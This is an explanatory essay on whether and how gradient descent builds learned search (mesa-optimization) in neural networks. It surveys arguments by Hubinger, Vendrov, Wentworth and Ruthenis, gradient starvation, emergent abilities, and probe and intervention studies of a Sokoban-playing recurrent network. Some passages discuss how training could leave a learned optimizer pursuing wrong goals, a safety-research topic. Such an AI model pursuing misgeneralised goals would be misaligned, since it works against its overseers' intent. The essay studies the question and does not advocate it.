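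People may do something similar. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* discusses the idea that the relative uncertainty of planning and habit determines which controls behaviour. In an experiment, *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty* found that people tended to plan more as a task became more complex, but fell back on habit when uncertainty was also high.

There is more direct evidence that gradient descent can learn how much to rely on flawed predictions. In *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. For each possible action, an agent simulated a short future. A learned encoder summarised each simulation, and the agent combined the summaries with the output of an ordinary network that responded directly to the current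 position.

With five-step simulations, the agents solved 85% of levels, compared with less than 60% for an ordinary agent and 70% for a larger one. Performance improved as the simulations lengthened from one step to three, five and fifteen, though the gains diminished. The best agents needed about 50 moves to solve a level, so simulations helped even when they covered only a small part of the solution.

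The researchers then substituted a much worse world model, in which objects appeared and disappeared as the simulation went on. The agents did about as well as before, which suggests they had learned to use the early predictions and ignore the later ones. A simpler agent scored each action by adding up predicted rewards and a final value estimate, and its performance collapsed with the bad model. That agent also lacked the direct network, so the comparison doesn't show how much the encoder alone contributed.

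In another variant, the world model predicted future positions but no rewards. These agents did worse at first, but after three billion steps they came close to the original agents' performance. Predicted positions can therefore help before a model can also predict rewards. The researchers had built the simulation loop themselves and trained the world model beforehand, so the experiment shows that agents can learn to use imperfect look-ahead, but it doesn't show that training can build look-ahead from heuristics.

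A small weight removes the dip, but it may also make learning very slow. If the network multiplies look-ahead's signal by 0.01 before adding it to the heuristics, the gradient that reaches the look-ahead machinery through the chosen move also shrinks by a factor of 100. A world model that also learns from its own prediction errors avoids much of this problem, because it can improve while look-ahead still has little influence.

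### Ruthenis's growing agent

Before *Value Formation*, Ruthenis gave a longer account of how an agent might grow from a bundle of heuristics. Ruthenis calls it highly speculative, expects its details to be wrong, and offers it mainly as an aid to intuition. The account follows a network that learns to play platform games and carries some memory from one moment to the next.

At first the network has rules such as "jump when a projectile approaches". Then the height of its jump starts to vary between levels. The network learns to check the height at the beginning of each level and adjust its rules. This is simple because only one number changes and each value always requires the same adjustment.

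Next, several features of the game start to vary together. In some levels, jumping also fires a weapon, so the network must avoid jumping near fragile vases, and must not jump to attack an enemy while under a spiked ceiling. With enough such combinations, the network can't memorise a response to each. Ruthenis argues that it would need to adjust its rules by trial and error during play, and would need an internal goal to judge which adjustments had worked.

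Trial and error can be fatal, so the network would do better to test adjustments to its heuristics on an internal model of a typical level. As levels became more varied, it would update this model to match the level in front of it. It could then try sequences of actions in the model and carry out those that led to its goal, which would be full planning. In this account, the network searches for better heuristics before it searches for better sequences of moves.

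Heuristics would outweigh the planner at first, and training would then shift weight towards whichever proved more useful. Ruthenis expects the planner to take over, partly because it would lead the network into unfamiliar situations where fixed heuristics fail, which would make planning even more useful. The arithmetic of the dip makes the early part of this shift plausible, but the planner would take over completely only if training rewarded success in unfamiliar situations. If training covers a narrow range of situations, heuristics that are right 90% of the time may keep determining the moves they already handle well.

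The step from known adjustments to trial and error needs more explanation than Ruthenis gives. An internal goal would be useful at that point, but training also needs a path of small improvements leading to it. A crude version of the goal might provide that path. For example, a rule against repeating a move that has just lost a life would improve play without a general goal, and training could later extend the rule to other kinds of failure.

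### From one goal to any goal

Search over subgoals breaks a problem into parts and searches for a way to complete each one. If a locked door blocks the exit, the network can look for a route to the key and then one through the door. This removes mistakes on problems too long for fixed-depth look-ahead, and it can greatly reduce computation. In the maze with ten junctions and 1,024 routes, a network that has identified a halfway point it must pass through can search five junctions at a time and compare only 32 + 32 = 64 routes.

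To work this way, the network must be able to change its search target. *Searching for Search* suggests that even a network trained on a single goal benefits from developing this ability, because each subproblem has its own target. The distance rule needs only a small change, putting the fixed 0 on the key's square instead of the exit's. Each new kind of target helps in the mazes that require it.

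Accepting any goal is a much bigger step and the least explained one in the sequence. The network can't represent "leave without being seen" or "finish with as many coins as possible" by marking one square with a 0. It needs a common way to represent very different goals, an evaluator that can score states against an unfamiliar goal, and a way to find promising plans for that goal. If the goal in training is always to reach the exit, developing these abilities beyond what subgoals require doesn't lower the loss.

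*Value Formation* assumes that training has just built a general-purpose search, and a footnote leaves the origin of this search open. The post later suggests that it might form in the mechanism that settles conflicts between heuristics, inside one heuristic, or in the world model, perhaps as part of a model of a person. One commenter thinks it probably comes from heuristics that control planning machinery. None of these suggestions describes a series of improvements that leads to general-purpose search.

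Ruthenis gives a little more detail about the game-playing agent. The network would acquire basic concepts that it could combine to represent new environments, and its goal would be one of those concepts. But Ruthenis treats generality as following almost directly once the network has enough concepts, and doesn't say which training losses each added concept would lower.

Old heuristics could help a network find plans. *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* argues that habits make planning for new goals feasible by narrowing the range of actions to consider, much as a skilled painter can draw a rabbit with mouse ears without having drawn one before. But the network would still have to learn to accept new goals as inputs. Wentworth's case for general-purpose search doesn't explain how it would learn this either, because it concerns why training might favour such search.

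## Would training choose search over more heuristics?

If gradient descent can reach both a good search and a larger set of heuristics, it might end up with either. It doesn't compare finished networks, so any preference has to come from the training process. Search might reach a lower loss on the training tasks. If both reach the same loss, a bias in the method, such as one towards small weights, might favour one of them. Whichever develops first also changes the gradient for everything that develops later.

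### Varied tasks

In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues described the features of tasks and training methods that they expected to favour learned search, including variety in the task. Simple rules play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network that learns the game doesn't need search. In a more varied task, a heuristic has to work in every situation that triggers it, whereas a search computes an action for the current situation, even if that situation never came up in training.

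Their toy model measures optimization in bits. Each bit halves the remaining options, so choosing one route out of 1,024 takes ten bits. Training can supply P bits in total, and the environment contains N kinds of situation that each need completely different behaviour. The network's own search supplies x bits in every situation, and training has to spend f(x) bits to build a search that strong. The rest goes into tuning heuristics, but it has to be split N ways. Each situation therefore gets

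x + (P − f(x))/N.

Adding one more bit of search takes about f′(x) bits of training, which would otherwise have added f′(x)/N bits of tuning to each situation. So strengthening the search helps more than tuning as long as f′(x) is less than N. Here is the result for a training budget of P = 1,000 and an invented function, f(x) = 10x².

| Kinds of situation (N) | Bits from search | Bits from heuristics | Total | Total without search |
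|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 100 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

As Hubinger and colleagues conclude, search comes to dominate as N grows. At N = 100, though, the best network uses both.

They acknowledge that the model makes questionable assumptions. The weakest may be that every situation needs its own behaviour. A million random mazes don't amount to N = 1,000,000 if "turn towards the exit" helps in most of them. Mazes that look different add little to N unless rules learned on some of them fail on others.

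The model also allows training to use bits on search before search brings any benefit. If building any search first took a fixed 500 bits, the best network with search would get 7.5 bits per situation at N = 100, which is worse than the 10 it could get from heuristics alone. At N = 1,000, search would still be much better, with about 7 bits compared with 1 from heuristics alone. But gradient descent can't set bits aside for a mechanism that doesn't help yet, so the model shows only when search would be worth having.

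### Short programs and fixed budgets

Hubinger and colleagues also expected pressure for compact policies to favour search. If a network were trained on a single maze with 10,000 two-way junctions, a list of the correct turns would take 10,000 bits, while a general maze-solving program of a few hundred characters might take 3,000. If training selected for the shortest description, it could produce a network that solves any maze after training on only one.

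Hubinger and colleagues thought almost every training method would have some bias towards simplicity, which favours search, whether from a penalty on the weights, the design of the network or its limited size. A penalty on running time would instead favour heuristics, because training can work out a heuristic once, while search has to be repeated every time the network runs. In 2019, developers of many models used vastly more computation to train them than to run them, and Hubinger and colleagues took this as a reason to expect heuristics. Memory helps search, since a network that can store intermediate results doesn't have to finish searching in one pass.

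In *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, Vendrov objected that short programs are often very slow. An extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order. It may be the shortest sorting program, but it needs over 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items. Programmers like short programs because they save programmers' time, whereas a network's designers fix how much computation it can do. Vendrov's illustration allows 50 steps in a row, with 100 million multiplications and additions per step and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. Training then adjusts the weights to perform as well as possible within those limits, and any computation the network uses to generate and score routes isn't available for a better policy.

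Vendrov agrees that training favours simplicity, but he thinks this means weights that are small overall, not algorithms with short descriptions. The difference matters for search. A program that applies the distance rule ten times is barely longer than one that applies it once, because it can use a loop. A network with separate layers needs ten copies of the rule, and *weight decay*, a common penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, applies to all of them. If the squared weights of one copy add up to 4, those of ten copies add up to 40. A recurrent network stores the rule only once, so its sum stays at 4.

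A commenter on Vendrov's post replied that training should still favour simple behaviours, because more settings of the weights produce them. If each weight a behaviour depends on must fall within a window covering 1% of its range, every extra weight cuts the number of suitable settings by a factor of 100. Vendrov answered that this argument needs further assumptions about which behaviours count as the same. The behaviour of a network that consists of one square table of numbers generally has no description shorter than the table itself. Neither Vendrov nor the commenter estimated what share of the possible weight settings produce search and what share produce heuristics. Without that estimate, the commenter's argument could support either.

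Vendrov made an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomised mazes. Where no shortcut works, search needs few resources compared with the alternatives, and even a weak bias towards simplicity could be enough for training to choose it. He also limited his claim to search, so training might still favour a network that represents an outcome and steers towards it, as a thermostat does, without comparing many options.

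### Wentworth's case for general-purpose search

Wentworth thought this objection addressed a crude kind of search. In the discussion under *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, he described listing possible actions and evaluating their consequences as "brute force search" and said it was wildly inefficient. Better methods rely on subproblems and good heuristics. In his own post on general-purpose search, he argued that both make training more likely to favour a search that can be used for new goals.

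A planner looking for a driving route from Los Angeles to Seattle might first look for a route to Sacramento, which is itself a route-finding problem. The planner can call itself on each leg of the trip if it accepts any start and destination, but not if Seattle is built in as the destination, even if people only ever ask for routes to Seattle.

A search that relies on heuristics need not be tied to one goal. A good rule for road trips is useless for moderating an online debate, but Wentworth points out that there are general ways to produce heuristics. The best understood is *relaxation*, in which the planner drops some of the constraints, solves the easier problem, and uses the answer as a guide to the full problem. In a maze, for example, dropping the walls leaves a straight line from each square to the target, and the lengths of those lines suggest which squares to explore first.

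He also observes that heuristics tend to depend on the environment much more than on the goal. Someone with a busy schedule benefits from choosing a time first, whether they are planning a workout or a shopping trip, because lack of time constrains both. A network could likewise store the solution to a common subproblem, such as getting through a particular door, and reuse it for many goals.

Wentworth again appeals to compactness, expecting training on many kinds of problem to favour a few general parts over many specialised ones, and therefore a search that takes its goal as an input. In a building with 50 rooms, rules for reaching the exit room have to cover 49 starting rooms. Rules for getting from any room to any other have to cover 2,450 pairs. A route-finder that accepts a destination can do both jobs with one map and one procedure.

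This partly answers Vendrov's point about how much computation search takes. In the maze with ten junctions, one known halfway point cut the number of routes from 1,024 to 64. If the network knows a point it must pass through after every second junction, it only has to compare four routes in each of five stretches, or 20 in all. But it first has to learn to find those points. The better its heuristics get, the fewer options it needs to compare, until it compares none. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as "search".

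Considering fewer candidates doesn't remove the limit on sequential steps, either. In Vendrov's imaginary 50-step network, an eight-step route-finding routine can run at most six times in sequence, and each run needs its own copy of the weights. Vendrov agreed with Wentworth that general ways of producing heuristics were a strong reason to expect training to select something like A*, and he added Wentworth's reply to his post as a caveat. But he thought the argument from recursion applied only to recurrent networks, and still rejected the claim that training favours short descriptions. By contrast, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues hypothesise in *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers* that the transformer's design helps, by biasing training towards a learned optimization process within a single pass.

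Wentworth's argument may hold even if training has no bias towards short descriptions. If a goal comes up in 1% of training examples, rules that serve only that goal learn from only that 1%, whereas a shared route-finder can learn from every example. Search could then improve faster than separate rules. This works only if training includes many goals and earlier heuristics haven't already removed most of the loss.

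### Heuristics that use up the gradient

Training is likely to learn heuristics before search, because each heuristic can be useful by itself. Suppose the network assigns probability p to the correct move and the loss is −log p, a standard choice. The gradient that raises the correct move's score then has size 1 − p. If heuristics raise p from 0.5 to 0.99, this gradient shrinks from 0.5 to 0.01, so any new computation that would raise the same score, including search, gets a fiftieth of the gradient it would have got before.

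In the earlier toy model of search, dividing every push by 100 makes everything take 100 times as long. Two missing parts would need 530 time units instead of 5.3, and three would need 9,950. Weight decay can also prevent the parts from forming at all. If the weakened push makes two small parts grow by 1% per time unit while weight decay shrinks them by 2%, they disappear.

Researchers call this *gradient starvation*. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term and tested the effect on pictures of cats and dogs, altered so that the light intensity indicated which animal was shown. The pictures still contained whiskers and other details that distinguish the animals, but each detail appeared far less often than the difference in light, and the network didn't learn them.

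*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a smaller experiment in which a network with 500 hidden units sorted points on a plane into two classes. Both coordinates of a point were informative. In one version, the researchers shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes. The network then used only the horizontal coordinate. Training for longer, adding weight decay or changing the optimizer didn't help. The paper also proves that, in simplified networks with two features whose learning is coupled, making the stronger feature stronger reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one.

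These experiments tested features of the input, not whole algorithms, though shortcuts can also cause networks trained on path-finding to fail. A half-built search should be at least as easy to starve of training signal as the vertical coordinate, because the coordinate was useful from the start and needed no other parts.

Ruthenis's *Greed Is the Root of This Evil* (2022) uses gradient starvation to explain how a network could end up with the wrong goals. The "greed" in the title refers to the requirement that every update improve performance immediately. Heuristics can respond only to things the network already represents. Early in training, a maze network might represent green arrows but not exits, so it would learn rules about arrows. By the time it represents exits, the arrow rules would work so well that replacing them would improve performance very little.

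Ruthenis expects general-purpose search to develop despite the heuristics, but late, because it is useful only with an advanced world model. Training then makes the search serve the existing heuristics, some of which become skills and others goals. In this account, making the search more powerful improves performance more than correcting a large collection of slightly wrong goals, so the goals change much less than the search does.

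Existing heuristics leave little gradient for building a better heuristic, and it isn't clear why search would be different. Ruthenis argues that general-purpose search can reproduce any heuristic with greater accuracy and flexibility, but only a finished search can do that. The problem is worse if general-purpose search is all-or-nothing, as Ruthenis finds plausible, because it would then have to appear whole, late in training, when the heuristics have left the least gradient to build it. The all-or-nothing view is doubtful, though, because a route-finder that accepts any square as its target already has some generality.

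### Hard examples

The starvation argument is strongest when heuristics do well on every example. Suppose instead that they give the correct move a probability of 0.99 in 95% of examples and 0.5 in the other 5%. The easy examples contribute 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 to the average push and the hard ones contribute 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, so the hard ones supply 72% of it.

*Gradient Starvation* includes a small example of this. When the researchers arranged the points so that no straight line could separate the classes, the quick feature wasn't enough to classify them all, and the network learned to use both coordinates. *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, which defends the idea that advanced agents end up organised around a single objective, argues more generally that a network that misses opportunities to do better will eventually score badly for it, so greedy training keeps pushing it towards pursuing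 the objective fully. This argument can apply only to opportunities that come up in training.

Training on hard examples won't necessarily produce search. If the same hard mazes are repeated, the network can memorise them. Using new mazes each time makes memorising useless, but an extra heuristic that works on many of them still improves performance. Examples can also be too hard, as the out-of-range graphs were in the connectivity experiments by Ye and colleagues.

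Training can favour search only if it includes examples that the heuristics get wrong and a weak search gets right. For the distance rule, these are mazes where a short path to the exit begins by leading away from it. A mix of shorter and longer detours would provide some gradient for improving the search until it used all the rounds the network has.

### A mixture without a search module

If heuristics continue to handle the easy cases and search develops only where they fail, training produces a network that uses both. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicts an even closer mixture, a stack of heuristics that includes pieces of search procedures, with no separate part of the network for search. It compares this to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who has no time for a proper tree search and relies on heuristics shaped by years of slower searching. With more time, the grandmaster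 would look a few moves ahead, skipping steps and ignoring most branches out of habit.

The prediction is based mostly on limited space. A network with n layers that could manage only n steps of tree search would probably do better with heuristics, and copying a clean loop into many layers would use a lot of space. But a transformer can do some things that resemble search. Attention can narrow a large set of options, and later computation can work on what remains. Every layer also reads from and adds to a shared store of information, so one layer could simulate an action and a later one could evaluate the result.

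The post also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. With its hand-coded tree search switched off, it still had a rating of 3,055, which the post says is higher than the best human players' ratings. As the post acknowledges, this doesn't show how the network chose its moves. It may have simulated moves internally, or its heuristics may have been good enough to approximate the results of search.

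On this view, mesa-optimization grows gradually as models become more capable, though a model's behaviour could still change sharply. The view depends on current designs, and according to the post, its arguments would need rethinking if networks became more recurrent. One of the post's testable predictions concerns the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. A standard exact method solves the problem for every smaller limit first and builds up from there. The post predicts that trained networks won't rediscover this method and will instead use heuristics that share some aspects of it.

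Another prediction is that a language model will use different circuits to choose moves in chess and in Go, although the same tree search could play both. Wentworth's argument suggests that the two games would share machinery, at least in a model that trains on enough kinds of problem. A commenter on *Clarifying mesa-optimization* expected a middle case, in which many heuristics call on general problem-solving routines that don't amount to a tree search. If a model turned out to use much of the same machinery for both games, the mixed view would have to include a general-purpose part. Separate circuits would be evidence against such a part, though each circuit might still search within its own game.

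## How could one tell gradual growth from a sudden jump?

Finding a search circuit in a finished network would show that training can produce search on that task, but not whether the search grew out of weaker versions that already helped or appeared all at once, because both histories could end in the same weights. To tell them apart, researchers need *checkpoints*, which are copies of the network saved at different points in training.

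*Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (Lam-Muir, 2026) gives an example of how much of a network's training history can be invisible once training is finished. Lam-Muir trained small recurrent transformers to start at one entity and follow a chain of relations to another. Each network moved on to longer chains once it got more than 95% of new chains right. One network was given the chains as arbitrary symbols, and the other as English-like sentences.

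The first network took 70 epochs (the study's unit of training time) to master three-step chains, and the second took 13,055. The second network then mastered four-step chains in eight epochs. During the 13,055 epochs, it never got more than 3 of 40 four-step chains right, and it ended with none right. A test of the finished networks would show only that both can follow the chains. Even the full record of their answers doesn't show whether the second network built machinery in the long stage that it reused in the short one.

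### Is the network searching at all?

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They applied several tests to a network that plays Sokoban, though each can miss something.

One test uses a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a given piece of information from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing an input. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square of the puzzle, whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction. They also trained probes on the raw puzzle for comparison. If those had done equally well, the original probes might have been computing the route themselves instead of finding it in the agent's activations.

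The conclusion drawn from a probe's accuracy can depend on the baseline. In one of Lam-Muir's tests, a probe picked the network's future answer out of 40 possibilities 5.6% of the time, more than twice the 2.5% expected from random guessing. But a baseline that used only the frequency of each answer scored 4.8%. Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. A simple probe might also miss a plan because it can't read the form in which the network stores it.

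An *intervention* changes a network's activations to test what they cause. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the activations to make the agent plan the long route. As a control, they added random changes of similar size, which in some tests sent the agent the long way about 30% of the time. If a targeted change works much more often than that, the plan influences the moves. But the network may still have formed only one plan and followed it. To test whether the network compares routes, a researcher could make the predicted result of one route worse and check whether the network switches to another.

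In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) use a similar test for text. They look for an internal signal that favours a word the model will write later. The model counts as planning if suppressing that signal early on changes the next word, changes at least one word in between, and removes the later word. They leave a case undecided if suppression produces nonsense or if the later word already appears in the prompt, because the model could then simply be attending to it. A model can pass this test without evaluating any alternative to that word, so passing is evidence of look-ahead but not necessarily of search.

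A network that searches may also do better with more time to compute. To test this, Bush and colleagues made their agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of internal computation. However, improvement wouldn't prove that a network searches, because extra rounds would also help a maze network that only erases dead ends. The test can also miss search, because a network that has already finished searching gains nothing from more time.

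Memorised responses work poorly in unfamiliar layouts, but some simple rules still succeed there. For example, keeping one hand on the wall solves any maze without loops. Conversely, a network that does search can fail in a new layout if its world model makes bad predictions there. No single test settles the question, but a network that passed all of them would be hard to explain without some form of planning.

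### Measuring the parts during training

To test for gradual growth, researchers would measure the world model, the evaluator and the selection mechanism separately at each checkpoint. In a maze network, they could test the world model by probing for the square each move leads to and checking the result against the real maze. They could test the evaluator by checking whether the network's internal scores rank squares correctly by distance to the exit. To test the selection mechanism, they could swap the scores of two moves and count how often the network's choice switches to match.

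Measuring each part separately can reveal growth that the overall loss hides. In the earlier toy model, raising all three parts from 0 to 0.1 barely lowers the loss below its starting value of 0.5. If a researcher supplies perfect versions of two parts, the third part, still at 0.1, lowers the loss to 0.405.

Singh and colleagues used this approach to explain delays in their matching circuit. Training with more pictures or more labels delayed the sudden drop in loss, and the two delays looked alike in the loss. When the researchers fixed the other parts in their trained state, they found that more pictures slowed the matching part and more labels slowed the copying part.

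Steady growth in the parts of search fits both gradual growth and a sudden jump, though, because each part may be growing for its own separate use. Disabling early look-ahead is a more direct test. At each checkpoint, researchers would block the signal from predicted states to the choice of move, leave the heuristics alone, and measure the loss again. If blocking the signal raises the loss while search is still weak, the weak search was already helping. If it lowers the loss, the weak search was doing harm, as it would if a true barrier lay between the heuristics and full search.

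If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret. The benefit may be too small to detect, as it would be on the toy model's plateau, or another part of the network may do the same job. Singh and colleagues found that removing any one of the second layer's eight attention heads barely affected accuracy, except that removing the strongest lowered it by about one percentage point. Yet accuracy was still about 98% with only the strongest head, and also with only the other seven. Removing one head at a time might have suggested that none of them mattered much, so it was more informative to leave one on and switch off the rest.

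Disabling parts of a network at several checkpoints can also reveal uses that later disappear. Singh and colleagues cut the direct connection from the first layer to the output in the finished network, leaving the matching circuit intact, and accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points. Earlier in training, the same connection had helped lower the loss.

Even if early look-ahead lowers the loss, the later search may not have grown out of it. To check, researchers could resume training from an early checkpoint with look-ahead blocked for a while. If search develops just as quickly once they remove the block, the early look-ahead wasn't a necessary step. If search develops much later or never, the early look-ahead probably helped to build it, although blocking it could also disrupt learning in other ways.

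### A sudden whole made of steady parts

Suppose a network makes 20-step plans, and a plan works only if every step is right. If errors are independent and the network gets each step right with probability p, the plan works with probability p²⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Plans that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

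Someone who counted only successful plans would see almost none at 80% accuracy per step, then a rapid rise. A test of 100 plans at that accuracy would have a 31% chance of showing no successes. Counting wrong steps instead would show steady progress throughout.

This kind of arithmetic was central to a dispute about *emergent abilities*, which small language models seem to lack and larger ones suddenly have. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of the reported jumps came from the choice of metric. They tested GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance jumped with model size when the whole answer had to be right, but the same answers showed smooth improvement when scored by the number of wrong *tokens*, the pieces of text a model outputs. When they used more test problems, even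 the smaller models scored above chance on whole answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed in an earlier list for BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing metrics. They also produced a jump on purpose. Image-reconstruction networks improved smoothly with size, but seemed to gain an ability suddenly when the researchers counted only images with an error below a chosen threshold. The researchers acknowledged that errors on different tokens aren't independent, and didn't claim that genuine emergence was impossible.

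Later work found jumps that remained under a different metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on two multiple-choice exams. Performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level, even when the researchers measured the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points to tasks such as modular arithmetic that still show jumps under other metrics. It also questions the score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps, because four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below the threshold for emergence despite the rise from 20% to 90%. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports breaks that occur together in several continuous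 measures.

So a jump in success rate is weak evidence of a coordinated jump inside the network, but it isn't always an illusion. Most of this dispute also compares models of different sizes, whereas the growth of search happens within one network during training.

The measure that matters most for gradient descent is the one it trains on. If training scores every step separately, going from 80% to 81% accuracy per step brings a clear reward. If training rewards only complete plans, the same improvement raises the success rate for complete plans by about 0.3 percentage points, while going from 98% to 99% raises it by 15. In that case, the flat part of the curve is an obstacle to learning, even though accuracy per step could improve smoothly.

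A smooth curve can also hide a jump. Suppose search suddenly solves mazes that make up 1% of the training set, cutting their loss from 2 to 0. An average loss of 0.5 would then fall only to 0.48, which is easy to overlook among other changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends checking claims of emergence with different metrics, on different slices of the data, and against the underlying mechanism. For search, the useful slice is the mazes that heuristics get wrong.

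Even a sharp change in the mechanism can have a gradual cause. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) studied the formation of matching circuits like the one Singh and colleagues analysed. The circuits appeared abruptly, but the training examples that contributed most to them were spread evenly over training. The circuits kept developing when the researchers masked 95% of the examples from the period when the change happened. The paper attributes the jump to influence that built up steadily until it crossed a threshold.

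### Choosing runs, checkpoints and problems

Averaging several training runs can make sudden changes look gradual. Suppose ten networks each jump from 0% to 100% at a different step, evenly spaced from 1,000 to 10,000. Their average climbs by ten percentage points every 1,000 steps, although no network improved gradually. This is a practical risk because *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that language models that differ only in their random seed can gain the same ability at different points in training.

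Random seeds can also make comparisons between model sizes misleading. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), networks trained on addition tended to do either well or badly on longer numbers, depending on the seed. Performance could therefore seem to improve smoothly with size in one series of models and jump in another.

Widely spaced checkpoints can make separate events look simultaneous. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) used ten checkpoints for each of three language models, and acknowledges that two changes that seemed to happen together in one model might prove separate with more closely spaced checkpoints. In all three models, most of the circuit it studied was already identifiable after 0.3% to 2% of training, so a study that saved its first checkpoint at 5% would have missed the main growth. Bush and colleagues saved their Sokoban agent every million steps for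 the first 50 million, which let them compare how its plans developed with how much it benefited from extra thinking time.

The test problems also have to stay the same. Lam-Muir wanted to track whether future answers became readable before the network could give them, which meant probing only chains it still got wrong. But chains left that group as the network learned them, and none stayed in it for the whole stage. A rising or falling curve could have reflected the changing mix of chains, so Lam-Muir didn't produce one. Measuring early look-ahead only on mazes a network still failed would cause the same problem, since the remaining mazes would be harder on average.

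Accuracy at each checkpoint also cannot replace tests of what the network is computing. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) followed models that reason in their internal states instead of in words. They edited problems so that both the required reasoning and the right answer changed. In some cases, accuracy rose over training while the models became less responsive to these edits. A maze network could likewise get better at typical mazes while relying less on prediction.

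### Layers are not checkpoints

A network's answer often improves from one layer to the next, or from one iteration to the next in a recurrent network. This improvement happens within a single run, whereas growth over training is a change in the weights between checkpoints. Layer-by-layer results from a finished chess network, for example, can't show the order in which training built its layers.

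A finished recurrent maze network with the distance rule improves its answers steadily over ten rounds, whether it learned the rule gradually or suddenly during training. All ten rounds use the same weights, so if the network had learned the rule suddenly, every round would have started working at once.

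## How did a Sokoban network learn to plan?

In the Sokoban levels that most researchers use, the player has to push four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight playing area. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there for good. One careless push can make a level unsolvable long before the player gets stuck.

A heuristic such as "push the nearest box onto the nearest target" solves some levels. It fails when that target is at the entrance to a corridor the player still needs to use.

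### A network with no built-in planner

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether a fairly generic network could learn to plan through reinforcement learning alone. Their network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), keeps its memory in a stack of grids called *channels*, each with one number for every square of the board. It updates every square with the same *kernels*, small tables of learned weights that it applies to the numbers on that square and its neighbours.

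The version that most later studies examine has three layers with 32 channels each. Before each move, it runs all three layers three times, for nine layers of sequential computation, then outputs a move and an estimate of future reward. It carries its memory over to the next move. The reward is 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and 10 for finishing the level, with a small penalty for every move. Training doesn't require the network to predict the next position, and the program contains no procedure for listing or comparing moves.

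This network solved 80% of new levels after 20 million training steps and 99% after a billion. It also solved more levels when the researchers made it wait before its first move. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues measured this effect in their own DRC and found that six waiting steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, though the benefit shrank slightly after 16 steps. Guez and colleagues treated such behaviour as a sign of planning, but it doesn't prove that the network searches, so later researchers looked inside the network.

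### A plan drawn on the board

The DRC that Bush and colleagues examined had trained for 250 million steps and solved 97.3% of new levels. Their probes predicted the agent's own steps, as well as which squares it would push a box off and in which direction. Bush and colleagues scored the probes with F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses and equals 1 for perfect predictions. At the second layer, probes that read the memory of a single square scored 0.91 to 0.93 for each direction of push. Probes that read the raw board scored only about 0.4, even when they were also given the eight surrounding squares.

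The network seems to store its plan as a map of arrows rather than a list of moves. When Bush and colleagues tried to read off the network's move two or ten steps ahead, their probes did only a little better than probes on the raw board.

The arrows also show the plan forming. Several routes grow at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes abandons one. In one level, it first planned to push a box down through a corridor to the nearest target. The box would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Within a few rounds, the network had replaced this route with a longer one that worked. Bush and colleagues compare the process to a parallel search from both ends. Their examples come from levels they designed to make plans easy to see, so they are weaker evidence than the interventions.

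The researchers tested the agent on levels with a short and a long route. In 200 levels, the agent chose its own path to the boxes, and in another 200 it chose a route for a box. They edited the agent's memory to mark the short route as unused and add an arrow at the start of the long one. The agent then took the long path in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer edited, and pushed the box along the long route in 56% to 81%. Random control edits had the same effect in about 30% of cases for paths and 4% to 32% for box routes.

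Another experiment used 200 levels with a target at the entrance to a corridor and a box right beside the target. The agent had to avoid pushing that box onto the target, because it needed to reach a second box at the far end of the corridor. It solved none of these levels without waiting time, but most of them with enough. Adding an arrow that meant "the agent will step into the corridor here" produced a similar improvement without any waiting. The arrow contained no information about the box, so the network must have used one part of its plan to correct another.

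### How the network extends and chooses routes

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the algorithm behind these maps in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They studied the 2024 paper's DRC, which had trained for two billion steps, and found they could read its plan without probes. Of its 96 channels, 59 store future moves, and the researchers call these *path channels*. For example, a high number on a square in a "push right" channel means the network plans to push a box right from that square.

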